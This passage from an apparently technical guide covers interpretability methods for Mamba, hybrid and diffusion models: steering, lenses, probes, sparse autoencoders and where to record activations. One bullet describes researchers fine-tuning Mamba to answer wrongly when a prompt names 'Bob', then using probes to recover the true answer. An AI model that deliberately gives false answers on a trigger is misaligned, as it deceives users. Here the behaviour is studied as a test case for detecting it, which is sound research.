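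When a model generates text, it normally writes its state to main memory after every token. *ReplaySSM* instead stores recent inputs and rebuilds the state only when necessary, which speeds up generation by up to 1.43 times. A recorder that copied the stored state would often get an outdated one.

States also take up a lot of space. A Mamba-2 layer with 80 heads, each with a state of 64 by 128 numbers, has a total state of 655,360 numbers. That is 256 times as many as in a residual stream vector of width 2,560.

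### Which transformer methods work on Mamba?

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. All three worked, with some differences:

- **Steering.** Adding a vector to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering the state also worked, but doing both had less effect than the sum of the two.
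- **Reading predictions from early layers.** The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, gave better predictions at later layers, as in transformers. The plain logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input tokens.
- **Probes for the right answer.** The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly when a prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained on prompts with "Alice" still found the right answer in prompts with "Bob", with AUROCs above 0.70 on harder questions.

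Researchers have applied linear probes and sparse autoencoders to Mamba, as in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). Methods that rely on attention weights can't be applied directly because Mamba has none. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's calculation to estimate how much each earlier token contributes to a later one, which gives information similar to attention weights.

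A recording of only the residual stream can miss information in the recurrent state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words according to their average effect on the model's later calculations. They scored how highly the lens ranked concepts that a model needs for an answer but that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. A score of 1 would mean that the lens always ranked the concept first.

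| Task for Mamba-2 | Residual stream | State | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |

One prompt was a question about what the U.S. state with the Space Needle borders to the north. In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer examined during the words "its northern border", and returned at the end. The reverse happened with a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" appeared in the residual stream but never among the state's top 100 words.

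As with transformers, the information that can be read from a recording may not be what drives the answer. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba's counterpart to the attention sink, in which Δ is unusually large at the start of a text and at line breaks. In Mamba-2, they picked out the heads whose Δ responded specifically to the start. Disabling these heads reduced the model's success at finding a fact in a long text from 30 out of 30 to 0. But disabling another set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, affected the model's loss at least as much. Changing Δ in the first set had little effect, while suppressing the heads' outputs did a lot of damage. The heads found by recording Δ were important, but they were not the only important ones, and most of their influence did not come through Δ.

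### Hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers, so they keep both a recurrent state and an attention cache, which stores vectors for every earlier token. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what each contributes in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had the models read some context, then erased either the state or the cache before asking a question.

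The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item from the context when they had only the cache, but never succeeded when they had only the state. When instructed to answer in a particular language, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the state and about 1% with only the cache. A model with only the cache could name French as the requested language and still answer in English.

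Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested by the second.

Wang and Reid, by contrast, could read several earlier words from the state of another hybrid, Nemotron-3.5. The results may differ because the models and tasks do, or because a lens can detect traces of a word that the model can't look up on request. In the experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, models with only the state often answered incorrectly that "sleep" had been in a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The state seems to preserve the general meaning of the list better than its exact words.

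Massive activations also follow a different pattern in hybrids, peaking just before each full attention layer (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*). Between peaks, activations averaged about 18% of the peak height in one design with a full attention layer every 12 layers, and 78% with one every three layers. Recording one layer earlier or later can therefore greatly change the length of the recorded vector. The token with the largest activation also changes from layer to layer, so Su and colleagues choose one token by the attention it receives and follow it through the network.

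They also set the four largest entries to zero at the input of each full attention layer, which lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 22% to 64% of its normal value. Massive activations can distort an analysis, but these models depend on them, so an analyst should exclude them from the comparison but keep them in the running model.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. The same network runs at every step, so each unit produces a series of activations for one image. The input is mostly noise in the early steps and almost a finished picture near the end.

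Diffusion image generators remove noise over many steps, so a probe trained on a recording that mixes steps can give misleading results. If most of the cat images come from early steps and most of the dog images from late ones, the probe can separate them by noise level alone. Each record needs the step's noise level as well as its number, because step 25 of 50 has a different amount of noise from step 25 of 100. Many image generators run the network twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without it, so the log has to show which run each record came from.

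*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares several ways to use sparse autoencoders across a diffusion model's time steps. Researchers can train a separate autoencoder for each step, but must then work out which features correspond across steps. They can train one at a single step and apply it to all the others, although it may not fit them well. They can also train one on all steps and give it the step as an extra input. The paper's own method describes the whole series of steps at once, so each feature has its own course over time.

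The same difficulty arises between parts of the network. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that separate autoencoders fit each part's activations well but make it hard to follow a feature from one part to another. It instead trains a single autoencoder on activations from several parts and all the steps.

The table lists where to record in each architecture, which analysis suits it and the error to check for first.

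| Architecture | Where to record | Suitable analysis | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | Channel maps, with positions | Probes or sparse autoencoders on each position; pooled vectors just before the last layer | Averaging hides small features and which ones occur together |
| Network with GELU, SwiGLU or tanh units | Weighted sums as well as outputs; both factors in SwiGLU | Slope and relative size of each unit's output | Counting exact zeros misses inactive units |
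| Transformer | Residual stream at each token and layer; attention patterns for sinks | Probes, lenses and patching, with and without the largest entries | Massive activations dominate lengths, averages and cosine similarity |
| Mixture of experts | Residual stream, chosen experts and their weights | Routing counts; statistics for each expert over the tokens it processed | Treating missing activations as zeros; too few examples of rare experts |
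| Recurrent or state-space model | Residual stream and state | Probes, steering and lenses on both | The hook copies the output but not the state |
| Hybrid | Residual stream, recurrent state and attention cache | Erasing or swapping the state and cache | Recording only one kind of memory, or comparing layers at different distances from full attention |
| Diffusion model | Maps at known noise levels | Comparisons within a step, or features followed across steps | Confusing the amount of noise with the content of the image |
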